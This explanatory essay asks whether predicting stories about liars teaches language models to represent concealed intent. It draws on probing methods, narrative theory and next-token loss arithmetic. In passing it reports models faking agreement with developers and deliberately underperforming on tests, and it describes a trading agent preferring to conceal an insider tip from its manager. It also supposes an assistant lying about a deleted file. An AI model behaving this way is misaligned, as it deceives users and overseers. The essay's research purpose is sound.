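# Does predicting stories about liars teach language models to represent concealed intent?

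## What would it mean for a model to represent concealed intent?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model learns to predict from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who hide things, such as spies, adulterers, embezzlers and unreliable narrators. Models themselves can also mislead people. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models faked agreement with their developers' aims, and others that showed models can deliberately underperform on tests.

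One hypothesis connects these two facts. To predict stories about liars well, a model may need internal variables that represent what a character believes, wants and hides. If training produces such variables, they might later help the model deceive on its own account. Having them would not make a model deceptive, just as a person can understand a con artist without conning anyone.

### How a language model learns

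A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability as the next token and "banana" a low one. To write a longer passage, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

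Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developers feed the model the start of a real passage, compare its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjust the model's parameters slightly so that it would give that token a higher probability another time. The penalty that this process reduces is the prediction loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, and training corrects them most strongly.

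Pretraining produces a base model, which continues more or less any text in the same manner. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a stable manner and rules. In one common method, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model towards the higher-rated answers. A base model can write as a climate scientist or as someone who thinks climate change is a hoax. Each of these is a persona, a type of speaker with typical traits, which the model infers from text and can write as. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the default persona, but, as von Klinski and colleagues point out, the model can still write as the others.

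Language models are trained to predict words, and the prediction loss has no explicit term for belief or motive. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that critics who conclude from this that such a system cannot really know anything confuse the purpose of the training with the means by which the system succeeds. Natural selection favored humans who reproduced, yet humans came to track the truth in at least some domains. By the same reasoning, a text predictor could come to track latent variables, which are facts that shape a text without appearing in it, such as whether a speaker is lying. This argument seems right, but it doesn't show that any model actually tracks such variables. On the related question of whether models track truth, Herrmann and Levinstein claim only a "live hypothesis".

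### A letter in a coat pocket

A short invented story helps to separate the things a model might be tracking.

> The post came at ten. Mara found a letter to Tom among the bills. It was from his brother in Lisbon, who had been urging him to move there. She put the letter in her coat pocket. At noon Tom asked whether anything had arrived. "The post hasn't come yet," Mara said.

The story doesn't contain the word "lie" or any statement of what Mara wants, but a reader easily infers both the lie and her goal. A model could represent some of what the reader infers but not the rest.

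At the crudest level, a model could represent only the topic, that the passage is about secrecy. It might detect this from the vocabulary alone (a letter, a pocket, a question, a denial), without representing who is lying to whom.

Tom's false belief is more specific. He thinks the post has not come, but it came two hours ago. To represent this, a model has to keep track of both whether the post has come and whether Tom thinks it has. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test this ability in people. In these tasks, a character misses a change in the world, and the reader must say what that character will think or do. This is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict what they will do.

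Concealed intent is a goal or motive that a character acts to keep another from knowing. Tom may leave for Lisbon if he reads the letter, so Mara wants him to believe that the post has not come. Her motive helps predict much more than her one remark at noon. It makes her more likely to burn the letter, get to the door first tomorrow, and change the subject when Tom mentions his brother. A model that represented only Tom's mistake would give no particular basis for predicting any of this.

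Small changes to the story pull the false belief and the intent apart.

| Version of the story | Does Tom believe something false about the post? | Does Mara want him to? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara pockets the letter and tells Tom that the post has not come | Yes | Yes |
| The post slips behind the doormat; Mara never sees it and tells Tom the same thing | Yes | No |
| Tom watches from the stairs as Mara pockets the letter; she tells him the same thing | No | Yes |
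| Mara and Tom are rehearsing a play in which her character says the line | No | No |

Mara's last line is identical in all four versions. If an experiment compared only the original version with unrelated honest stories, a difference inside the model could reflect the topic, Tom's belief or Mara's motive, and researchers couldn't tell which.

How well a model represents Mara's intent doesn't establish whether the model can deceive someone itself, or whether it is inclined to. Suppose an AI assistant accidentally deletes a user's file and then tells the user that the file never existed. To do this deliberately, the assistant would have to apply to itself and the user the kind of inference it can make about Mara and Tom. A model might represent lies in stories very well and be able to tell one on request, yet show no inclination to lie unasked.

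### Reading and changing a model's internal state

As a model processes a passage, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. We can picture the activations at one token and one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where passages that the model processes similarly lie near each other.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for lying, they might collect a thousand short stories, half of which end with a lie, record the activations at the last token of each, and fit a flat boundary that separates the two halves. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) formally defines a probe as a function that takes an activation and returns a probability for each label, such as 90% "lying" and 10% "honest". The probe's only input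 is the activations, not the text, so if it sorts new stories correctly, the activations must contain something that correlates with the label.

Steering means adding a direction to the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose a probe has found a direction that seems to represent Mara's intent. If it does, adding it while the model processes the doormat version should make the model continue the story as though she had hidden the letter.

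Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, to find which parts cause an answer. The textbook example in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, uses one sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another that places the Colosseum in Rome. The researcher runs the model on both, copies the activations of one component from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, and checks how far "Paris" comes back as the prediction:

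effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Here P is the probability of "Paris", the clean run is the one about the Eiffel Tower, and the corrupted run is the one about the Colosseum. If the probability is 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 70% after the copy, the effect is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, and that component carries most of the relevant information. In the letter example, the two runs would be the pocket version and the doormat version, and the researcher would look for the activations that change the model's prediction of what Mara will do next.

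### Four standards of evidence

A claim that a model represents concealed intent needs four things behind it:

1. A probe can decode the property from the model's activations.
2. The probe still works on new text that differs from its training examples.
3. Changing the activations changes the output in the way that the claim predicts.
4. Simpler cues, such as vocabulary, cannot account for the result.

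A successful probe meets only the first of these, which is the easiest to meet, partly because a probe can do well by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers train the probe on random labels assigned to each word. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its success reflects its own capacity to memorise.

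Vocabulary is a harder problem to remove, as Barenholtz (2026) shows in *World Properties without World Models*. Barenholtz reran published probing tests with static word vectors in place of the language model's activations. A static vector gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words it tends to appear near in ordinary text, and averaging the vectors over a story discards word order. For one test, a model wrote stories about characters who felt one of twelve emotions, with instructions never to name the emotion. The averaged vectors were still enough to identify the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Stories about grief share other words even when they never use the word "grief".

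Averaged vectors might well flag the letter story as a story about deceit, for the same reason. They could not distinguish "Mara hid the letter from Tom" from "Tom hid the letter from Mara", because the two sentences contain the same words. So the persuasive experiments hold the wording nearly constant and change who knows or wants what. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack richer representations. The models beat the word vectors on several of the tests, sometimes by a lot, and the vector results have no bearing on those from steering.

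Probes also fail to generalise. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on a dataset of common facts. When negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in negated ones. Lying also has many correlates that a probe could detect instead, such as high stakes, villains and an unhappy mood. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that two existing deception probes often fired on harmless sarcasm and on recitations of a deceptive line.

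A model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that probing gives an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports an example from one model, Qwen3 14B. Probes often recovered the link between a concept and its parent category with reasonable accuracy, but the directions they found had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

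Harding adds a requirement that philosophers have long placed on representations, that they can be wrong. Suppose a model continues the letter story as if Mara were honest. If the model represents her intent, its activations should then be on the "honest" side, and pushing them to the other side should correct the continuation. An intervention that fixes a mistake this way is unusually good evidence, but it is rare. van Duijn and colleagues call causal evidence for cognitive claims scarce, partly because interventions require access to a model's weights, which mostly limits the work to small models and narrow tasks.

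A failed attempt at steering weakens a causal claim, but the probe may still be useful as a detector. As Gupta and colleagues note, the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best direction for steering it. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the right one. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), earlier studies found that probes can identify whether a statement is true more accurately than the model's own answers do.

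### What counts as deception

Deception means acting to give someone a false belief because that belief serves the deceiver's goal. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in which a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief while knowing or believing it to be false. It excludes honest error, although some philosophers allow for inadvertent deception. It also excludes novels, jokes and plays that nobody intends the audience to take as fact. Deception doesn't require lying. Mara could have truthfully said "I've been in the garden since eleven" and let Tom draw the wrong conclusion, or kept quiet when he remarked that the postman was late.

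This is difficult to apply to language models because people disagree about whether models have intentions at all. Two surveys avoid the dispute. *AI Deception* (2023) does not strictly require a system to have the goal of producing false beliefs. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), sets intentions aside and focuses on whether a system's signals lead someone to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. This approach is sensible for classifying risks, since the victim is no better off if the system had no intent. It is less helpful for explaining where deception comes from, because it leaves out the hidden aim whose existence is in doubt.

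In a thought experiment, Shkolnikov (2026, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*) describes a program that tosses two coins. One coin decides whether the program prints that it "will" or "will not" trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it prints that it "will" or "will not" admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and will not admit it. That output looks deceitful, but nothing in the program chose concealment for its effect on anyone.

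The word "because" in the definition excludes the coins, and researchers can test whether it applies without settling whether models have minds. They change whether a falsehood would mislead its recipient and see whether the model's preference for the falsehood changes. Shkolnikov did this with a fictional trading agent that had acted on a secret tip and then had to report to its manager, Amy. The preference for concealing the tip was higher when Amy did not already know about it than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points in Qwen 3.6 27B. So the recipient's knowledge affects these models' preferences, but it is hard to say how much, because the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. Under negative phrasings, it shrank to 8 points and 1 point.

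Even there, the trader was a character and its situation came from the prompt. Shkolnikov stresses that assigning a goal to a character in a prompt does not make it the model's own goal. If a novelist asks a model to write Mara's reply to Tom and it writes "The post hasn't come yet," the model deceives nobody. But an assistant that had just read the delivery notice would be deceiving its user if it said the same thing because the user's ignorance served a goal it was pursuing.

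## What must a reader work out when a character or narrator lies?

A reader catches Mara's lie easily, because the author has already shown her putting the letter in her pocket. Another author could tell the same events from Tom's side:

> Tom came in at noon and asked whether anything had arrived. "The post hasn't come yet," Mara said. She was wearing her coat indoors.

Mara has done the same things for the same reason, but the reader now has little evidence besides a coat. So how hard it is to detect a lie in fiction depends on both the lie and how the author presents it.

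### Events and their telling

Narrative theory, the study of how stories work, separates the events of a story from the way a narrator presents them. The reader sees only the presentation and has to reconstruct the events from it. If a narrator reports the facts wrongly, the reader infers what happened and compares it with the narrator's version. Shen (2011), in *Unreliability*, attributes this account to the critic Seymour Chatman.

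The French theorist Gérard Genette introduced the term focalization in 1972 for the way a narrative restricts information relative to what the narrator and the characters know. *Focalization* (Niederhoff, 2011) describes Genette's three types of focalization, which the letter story can illustrate.

| Type of focalization | What the narrator tells | The letter story told this way |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (narrator > character) | More than any character knows | Mara hid the letter because she feared Tom would leave. Tom suspected nothing. |
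| Internal (narrator = character) | Only what one character knows | Tom asked about the post. Mara said it hadn't come, and he went back to the garden. |
| External (narrator < character) | Less than the characters know | Mara put the letter in her pocket. At noon she told Tom that the post hadn't come. |

With zero focalization, the reader learns of the lie and the motive directly. With external focalization, the reader has to infer both from what Mara does. With internal focalization limited to Tom, the reader has almost nothing to infer them from.

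Genette also distinguished who sees from who speaks, which earlier critics had treated as one question. Niederhoff's example is the opening of *Great Expectations*, in which a small boy draws fanciful conclusions about his dead family from the shape of their tombstones. The narrator is the same person as an adult, and he describes the boy's thoughts in elaborate, ironic language that no child would use. A narrator can therefore know much more than the person whose experience he describes. A narrator with a secret can also deceive by leaving out something that the chosen focalization should include, which Genette called paralipsis.

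Dramatic irony arises when the reader knows something that a character doesn't. In the original letter story, the reader has to keep track of both Tom's version of the morning and the true one, and Mara's remark at noon means something different in each. If the story is told from Tom's side, it has no dramatic irony on a first reading, because the reader knows no more than he does.

### Minds inside minds

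To follow a lie, a reader usually has to work out what one character thinks about another character's thoughts. The literary scholar Lisa Zunshine (2003), in *Theory of Mind and Experimental Representations of Fictional Consciousness*, borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A film's hero smiles at the villain, and the audience at once concludes that he wants her to think that he doesn't know that she intends to cheat her brother. That conclusion contains four nested mental states: wanting, thinking, not knowing and intending. The smile alone would fit affection just as well.

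Mara's lie is shallower. She wants Tom to think that the post hasn't come, which makes two levels. If Tom saw her take the letter and decided to play along, there would be three, because he would want her to think that he believed her.

People can follow a few levels of nested mental states well but struggle with more. Zunshine reports experiments in which Robin Dunbar and colleagues gave people short stories about everyday schemes, such as persuading a boss to grant a pay rise, and then asked questions involving more and more levels. Error rates were 5–10% up to the fourth level but nearly 60% at the fifth. The same people made errors only about 5% of the time on chains of physical cause and effect, even with six links. The difficulty therefore came from the nesting of mental states rather than the length of the chain.

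Whalen, Zunshine and Holquist (2015), in *Increases in Perspective Embedding Increase Reading Time Even with Typical Text Presentation*, gave 16 adults 84 vignettes of equal length. Reading time rose steadily from one level of embedded mental states to five, and accuracy fell at the fifth. But vignettes with no mental states took about as long to read as those with three or four levels, and some of the questions at the fifth level had debatable answers. The depth at which human readers fail is therefore uncertain. Most lies in fiction probably don't come near it, since Zunshine estimates that most literature works at the third level (cited in the 2015 paper).

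Alan Palmer, another literary scholar, makes the strongest claim about how central this is to reading. In *Universal minds* (2007), he argues that fiction is essentially a way of showing how its characters' minds work. Grethlein (2015), in *Is Narrative "The Description of Fictional Mental Functioning"?*, explains the mechanism Palmer proposes. Each time a character's name appears, the reader attaches it to a mind that has continued to exist since the last mention, with its own memories, beliefs and plans. If Mara goes out to buy bread three chapters later, the reader understands that she still has a letter to hide, even if the author doesn't mention it.

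Grethlein thinks this fits the modern novel much better than it fits most stories. His counterexample is the *Ethiopica*, a Greek romance probably from the third or fourth century. A brigand chief named Thyamis captures the heroine, Charicleia, and wants to marry her. She tells him that she is a priestess and that her lover is her brother, and she persuades him to wait until they reach Memphis, where she can give up her priesthood. According to Grethlein, readers want to know which parts of her story are true and how long Thyamis will believe it, and they don't pore over the psychology of either character.

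That last question seems to need at least a little theory of mind, because the lie works only as long as Thyamis believes it. Still, a reader could follow most of the episode in Grethlein's example by representing only a false claim, a man who accepts it and a deadline. Someone who had read many romances might not need even that, since captive heroines in romances often stall. A language model could likewise continue such a scene plausibly from its knowledge of plots.

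### Narrators whom the reader has to correct

In the letter story, the narrator exposes Mara. In other stories, the reader can't take the narrator at their word. The critic Wayne Booth named this figure the unreliable narrator in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). Booth called narrators reliable if they speak and act in accordance with the norms of the work, and unreliable if they don't. He took these norms to be those of an "implied author", the version of the author that a reader infers from the work.

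Shen gives an example from Ambrose Bierce's story "Oil of Dog". The narrator recalls how, as a boy, he helped his "honest" mother throw babies into a river, which he assumes nature provided for that purpose. He reports the events accurately, but the reader concludes that Bierce doesn't share his view of his mother or the river. Booth described this as a secret communion between the implied author and the reader behind the narrator's back.

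Booth's account does not strictly require a narrator who says "I". Álvarez-Amorós (2021), in *Revisiting 'Third-Person' Narrative Unreliability*, argues that third-person narration can be unreliable when it adopts a character's distorted view. In telling Tom's side of the letter story, for example, an author might write "The post was late again" as plain narration, although this is only what Tom believes.

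James Phelan later divided unreliability more finely, into six kinds. Narrators report, interpret and evaluate events, and they can do each of these wrongly or insufficiently. The invented lines below show what each kind might look like if Mara told the story herself, years later.

| Job | Wrong | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Misreporting: "No letter came that day." | Underreporting: "The post that day was mostly bills." |
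| Interpreting | Misinterpreting: "His brother only wrote to annoy me." | Underinterpreting: "Tom had begun to meet the postman at the gate. He liked the fresh air." |
| Evaluating | Misevaluating: "It was the kindest thing I ever did for him." | Underevaluating: "It was a little naughty of me, perhaps." |

These kinds of unreliability often occur together, and a narrator can be reliable in some respects but not others. Only some kinds involve deceit. In the line about the postman, for example, Mara hides nothing. She hasn't noticed that Tom suspects her, so the reader understands her situation better than she does.

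Even a plainly false report doesn't show that a narrator is lying. Shen cites Monika Fludernik's observation that it may come from deliberate lying, lack of information or a disturbed mind, and counts the narrator as unreliable in all three cases. Mara's report about the letter is false whether she pocketed it or never saw it fall behind the doormat, but she is lying only if she pocketed it. A reader or a model can therefore correctly conclude that a narrator is wrong without knowing whether the narrator is hiding something.

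In *Reconceptualizing the Theory and Generic Scope of Unreliable Narration*, Ansgar Nünning objects to using the implied author as the standard for deciding that a narrator is wrong, because readers construct this figure themselves. In practice, he argues, critics compare the narrator with their own ideas of common sense and decency. When a text contradicts itself or clashes with what readers know of the world, they make sense of it by deciding that the narrator is unreliable. That judgement depends at least as much on the reader's model of the world as on the text. He suggests, for example, that a person who had grown up watching a beloved mother dispose of babies would find nothing objectionable in Bierce's stories.

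On this view, a reader needs background knowledge, including how people normally behave, what people in a given period considered moral and what is usual in a genre. A narrator who would seem mad in a realistic novel may be trustworthy in science fiction. Nünning accepts that the text can also supply clues, such as a gap between what narrators say and what they do, and that readers trust a narrator by default and need a reason to stop.

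Shen replies that some readings are mistakes. People who see nothing wrong with the narrator of *Lolita*, a man who abuses a child, have missed what Nabokov meant them to find. Shen also points out that Nünning often asks which signals reveal an unreliable narrator, and so assumes there is something to find. Shen seems to have the stronger position on whether a reading can be correct, but Nünning is surely right about what recognising an unreliable narrator requires. Texts rarely label a narrator as unreliable, so a language model can recognise one only if training has also given it a fairly good idea of what normal people notice, admit and condemn.

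### True sentences that mislead

Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) shows that a narrator can deceive readers while falsifying little. The narrator, a village doctor named Sheppard, describes helping the detective Hercule Poirot investigate the stabbing of Sheppard's friend Ackroyd. Near the end, Poirot reveals that Sheppard is the murderer.

Sheppard's account of the evening is mostly accurate. He writes that a letter reached Ackroyd's study at 8:40 and that he left Ackroyd at 8:50 with the letter still unread. Both statements are true, and he killed Ackroyd in the ten minutes between those times. According to the study guide LitCharts, he also rigged a dictaphone to go off at 9:30, like an alarm clock, so that people outside the room would think Ackroyd was still alive.

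Sheppard then mentions that he paused at the door, looked back and wondered whether he had left anything undone. He seems like a conscientious doctor until a second reading, when it is clear that he was a murderer checking the room. Later, when he is briefly alone with the body after it is discovered, he does "what little had to be done". He was putting the dictaphone back in his bag and pushing a chair back into place, though a reader naturally thinks of a doctor's duties.

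This is underreporting in Phelan's terms and paralipsis in Genette's, since the reader shares Sheppard's view of everything except what matters most. It also shows why checking statements for truth is a poor way to detect deceit, because each of these sentences would pass. Sheppard's intent appears only in what he chooses to include and leave out, and to see it the reader has to ask what he gains by telling the evening this way.

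The novel also contains ordinary lies. When Sheppard's telephone rings that night, he tells his sister that Ackroyd's butler has called to report the murder. The butler made no such call, but Sheppard accurately tells the reader what he said to her. Abbas's stylistic study of the novel examines deception between characters separately from the narrator's deception of the reader. Sources differ on whether Sheppard ever lies outright to the reader. The Open University's *The Purloined Killer* suggests that his dishonesty may consist entirely of omission, while LitCharts' *Unreliable Narrator* says that almost all his lying is by omission.

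The book's history also supports Nünning. Its first readers had good reason to trust Sheppard, because they expected the narrator of a detective story to be honest. Readers of the genre no longer assume this, partly because of Christie, so a modern reader of the same text is likely to suspect Sheppard much sooner.

### Stated, hinted and withheld lies

Authors differ greatly in how much of this work they leave to the reader. At one extreme, they leave none. In "'The post hasn't come yet,' Mara lied", the author uses the verb to label the remark as deliberately false. To use that label, a model needs to learn little more than that the words before "lied" are untrue and that other characters may believe them. It doesn't need to work out why Mara would say them.

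Explicit statements can also describe complicated situations. Zunshine analyses a scene in Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* in which Hugh Whitbread shows off his silver pen while drafting a letter to *The Times* for Lady Bruton, and Richard Dalloway looks on, unimpressed. By Zunshine's count, a reader must track up to six levels of nested mental states to follow the scene fully. But Woolf gives the reader much of this by stating what Richard and Lady Bruton feel.

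Elsewhere in the same novel, Peter Walsh visits Clarissa Dalloway after many years and trembles as he takes her hands. Woolf doesn't explain the trembling, but readers attribute it to emotion rather than Parkinson's disease. Zunshine argues that readers treat behaviour as a sign of a mental state unless the author gives them another cause. Ernest Hemingway relied on the same habit when he ended *A Farewell to Arms* with a bereaved man walking back to his hotel in the rain. In the original letter story, too, the reader has to combine an action at ten with a denial at noon and then supply the motive.

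When a lie is withheld and the author gives no clues, even a perfect reader can't identify the liar before the reveal and can at best suspect one on general grounds. With clues, such as Sheppard's missing ten minutes, a reader can do better, and so in principle can a model predicting what comes next. After the reveal, the inference is easy because the author usually explains the lie. In his last chapter, Sheppard quotes some of his own misleading sentences and points out, with some pride, what they left out. A model trained on that chapter sees examples of deceptive writing paired with explanations.

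Because of these differences, the amount of fiction in a training corpus is a poor measure of how much practice a model gets at inferring intent. Whalen and colleagues suggest that popular fiction marks mental states more openly than the works studied in literature classes. If so, a corpus with a large share of popular novels would contain many liars but relatively few who are hard to detect.

The available figures are even coarser. The Pile, an open training corpus from 2020, took about 15% of its text by weight from three collections of books. That percentage includes both novels and nonfiction, and it doesn't measure how many of the books contain deception or how many leave the reader to discover it. It also leaves out deception outside books, and Shen notes that autobiographies, news reports and everyday conversation have unreliable narrators too.

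### Testing models on unreliable narrators

*Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether language models can recognise unreliable narrators. Its dataset, TUNa, contains 817 short first-person texts: 499 passages of fiction from Project Gutenberg, 106 blog posts, 112 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 100 hotel reviews. Ten annotators who had, or were studying for, degrees in English literature labelled the texts, and at least two read each one. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

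The annotators looked for three kinds of unreliability:

- **Intra-narrational:** the narrator's own language raises doubts, for example through repeated hedging, a defensive tone or an admission of poor memory.
- **Inter-narrational:** another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator looks back on an unreliable past self and shows no sign of having changed.
- **Inter-textual:** the narrator resembles a stock unreliable character, namely the naïf, the madman, the clown or the pícaro, a cunning rogue.

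Brei and colleagues tested six language models with up to three worked examples in the prompt, and also trained the four open models on the fiction passages. They scored the models with macro F1, which measures how well a model finds the true cases of each label while avoiding false alarms, and counts rare labels as much as common ones. The best average scores across all four sources were low.

| Kind of unreliability | Possible labels | Random guessing, if labels were equally common | Best score | Best model |
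|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-narrational | 2 | 50 | 64 | Llama 3.3 70B, one example |
| Inter-narrational | 3 | 33 | 36 | Phi-3 medium, trained on fiction |
| Inter-textual | 5 | 20 | 31 | Llama 3.3 70B, one example |

If some labels were rarer than others, random guessing would score somewhat lower than the table shows, so the models may have done a little better relative to chance than they seem to. Still, none did well, and even o3-mini, the only one built to reason at length before answering, scored below 45 on the first task and below 17 on the third. All six models are far weaker than the best current ones, so these scores are little guide to what models can do now.

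Training on literature improved some scores. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the clearer fiction passages first and the more ambiguous ones afterwards. Compared with the same model given no examples, its average rose from 49 to 57 on the first task and from 24 to 34 on the second, but only from 18 to 19 on the third. Some of the gain carried over to ordinary writing. On hotel reviews, its score for the first task rose from 58 to 67, but on blog posts, its score for stock characters fell from 24 to 20. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B got worse on the first and third tasks after the same training. The small model seems to have learned much more from fiction about verbal habits, which are the easiest signs to find, than about what sort of person was speaking.

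Some of the models' errors may come from labels that a sensible reader could reject. The annotators labelled one hotel guest a pícaro partly because the guest had put "free breakfast" in quotation marks. They counted another guest as contradicted by a second character because a friend had recommended the hotel that the guest disliked.

More importantly for concealed intent, TUNa leaves out liars by design. Brei and colleagues attribute to Booth the rule that conscious lying is not a form of unreliable narration, though Booth wrote only that unreliability is "more often" a matter of narrators who are unaware of their failings. The researchers applied the stricter rule consistently, using only the real hotel reviews from a collection that also contained fake ones written to deceive. TUNa therefore tests whether a model can tell that a speaker needs correcting, and it would exclude Dr Sheppard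 because he knows exactly what he has left out.

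## Why would predicting the next word reward tracking what a speaker hides?

Suppose a language model is given *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* up to the sentence in which Poirot names the murderer. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer that Dr Sheppard is probably guilty. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has used a similar example to argue that good prediction requires understanding.

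### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever was using the mystery novel example by October 2021, in Scale AI's *What's Next for AI Systems & Language Models* (2021). He gave a fuller version a year later in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). In this version, a system has read a mystery novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. A person who has paid close attention can often guess the name, or at least narrow it down to two or three. If a neural network can do this too, Sutskever argues, it must have understood something significant about the novel. He repeated the example to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in an interview transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), adding that text is "a projection of the world", so a model that predicts it well learns about people's hopes, dreams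 and motivations.

The argument supports treating a good guess as evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that training will produce good guesses. Training reduces the loss over all tokens, and the culprit's name is one token in perhaps 100,000. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits. A token adds 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8. In a novel with eight equally likely suspects, narrowing the list to two lowers the loss on the name by 2 bits, or 0.00002 bits per token when averaged over the book.

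A model could also predict the culprit's name without following the evidence. It could learn from other detective novels that the first person the police arrest is usually innocent, or its training data may include a review that gives away the ending.

Still, long before the last page, a murderer's secret affects what he says at dinner, which questions he avoids and where he goes at night. The value of tracking a secret depends on how often it changes what comes next, and we can't estimate that from the detective example.

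### Inferring who is writing

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues more generally that a model can predict the rest of a document better if it infers what sort of person wrote the beginning. The people who wrote a model's training text disagree about almost everything, so the text as a whole is incoherent, but a single document usually comes from one person with fairly consistent beliefs and goals. Few people think that rutabagas are sentient, for example, but a model continuing "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" has to predict what else someone who thinks so would believe.

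Andreas describes writers with the belief-desire-intention model from philosophy. Writers have beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. These lead to an intention to communicate something, which produces the text. A language model receives only the text. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind it, and that these representations then affect what the models write. The claim covers people mentioned in a text as well as its author. This matters for fiction such as the letter story, where the liar is Mara rather than the author.

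Andreas generated an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas then trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first type of author, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

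Andreas recounts an older result from real text that Sutskever also cites. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive, and it predicted ratings with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit by hand changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

In both cases the latent variable is unlabelled, but nobody is trying to hide it. The encyclopedia's contributors write what they believe, and reviewers want readers to know whether they liked the product. One of Andreas's samples from GPT-3 does involve concealment. Syd eats Lou's lunch, then refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. But one sample doesn't show how much training rewards a model for getting concealment right.

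### What one hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated the reward in a very simple case. Their artificial text consists of sequences of four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, a sequence is true and both of its attributes are correct. Otherwise, both attributes are random draws from a list of N attributes.

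The hidden truth bit, T, is 1 for a true sequence and 0 for a random one. It never appears in the text, but the first pair nearly reveals it. A sequence that starts "France Lima" must be random, so a model should not confidently predict "Tokyo" after "Japan".

Suppose a model has memorised all the correct pairs but ignores T. Its best prediction for the last token is:

a = P(correct attribute) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

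b = P(each wrong attribute) = (1 − ρ)/N

The correct attribute gets the extra (1 − ρ)/N because a random draw sometimes hits it by luck. The model's average loss on the last token is:

L(without T) = −a log₂ a − (N − 1) b log₂ b

A model that knows T pays nothing on true sequences, because it is certain of the answer. On random sequences it can only spread its bets evenly, which costs log₂ N bits:

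L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log₂ N

Now let the list of attributes grow very long. Then a approaches ρ, and the second term of L(without T) approaches −(1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ N. The last part of this cancels when we subtract L(with T), which leaves:

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) = H₂(ρ)

H₂ is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. With a long list, the last token reveals whether the sequence was true, so a model that has already inferred this has a lower prediction loss on that token.

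The extra loss a model incurs by ignoring T differs greatly between true and random sequences, which can't be seen from the average. The table shows this extra loss, in bits, for each.

| Share of true sequences (ρ) | Extra loss on a true sequence | Extra loss on a random sequence | Average saving from knowing T, H₂(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

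As falsehoods become rarer, tracking them reduces average prediction loss by less, but each falsehood produces a larger loss in a model that ignores the possibility of lying. Most people in most texts are not lying, so the bottom row is probably closest to ordinary text. A model that always ignored that possibility would predict well nearly all the time and occasionally incur a large loss.

These values are upper limits, reached only if the two pairs are always both true or both random and the model can tell which from the first pair. If the first pair had no bearing on the second, inferring T would not help the model predict the second. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that in real text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis.

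### How a small model finds the bit

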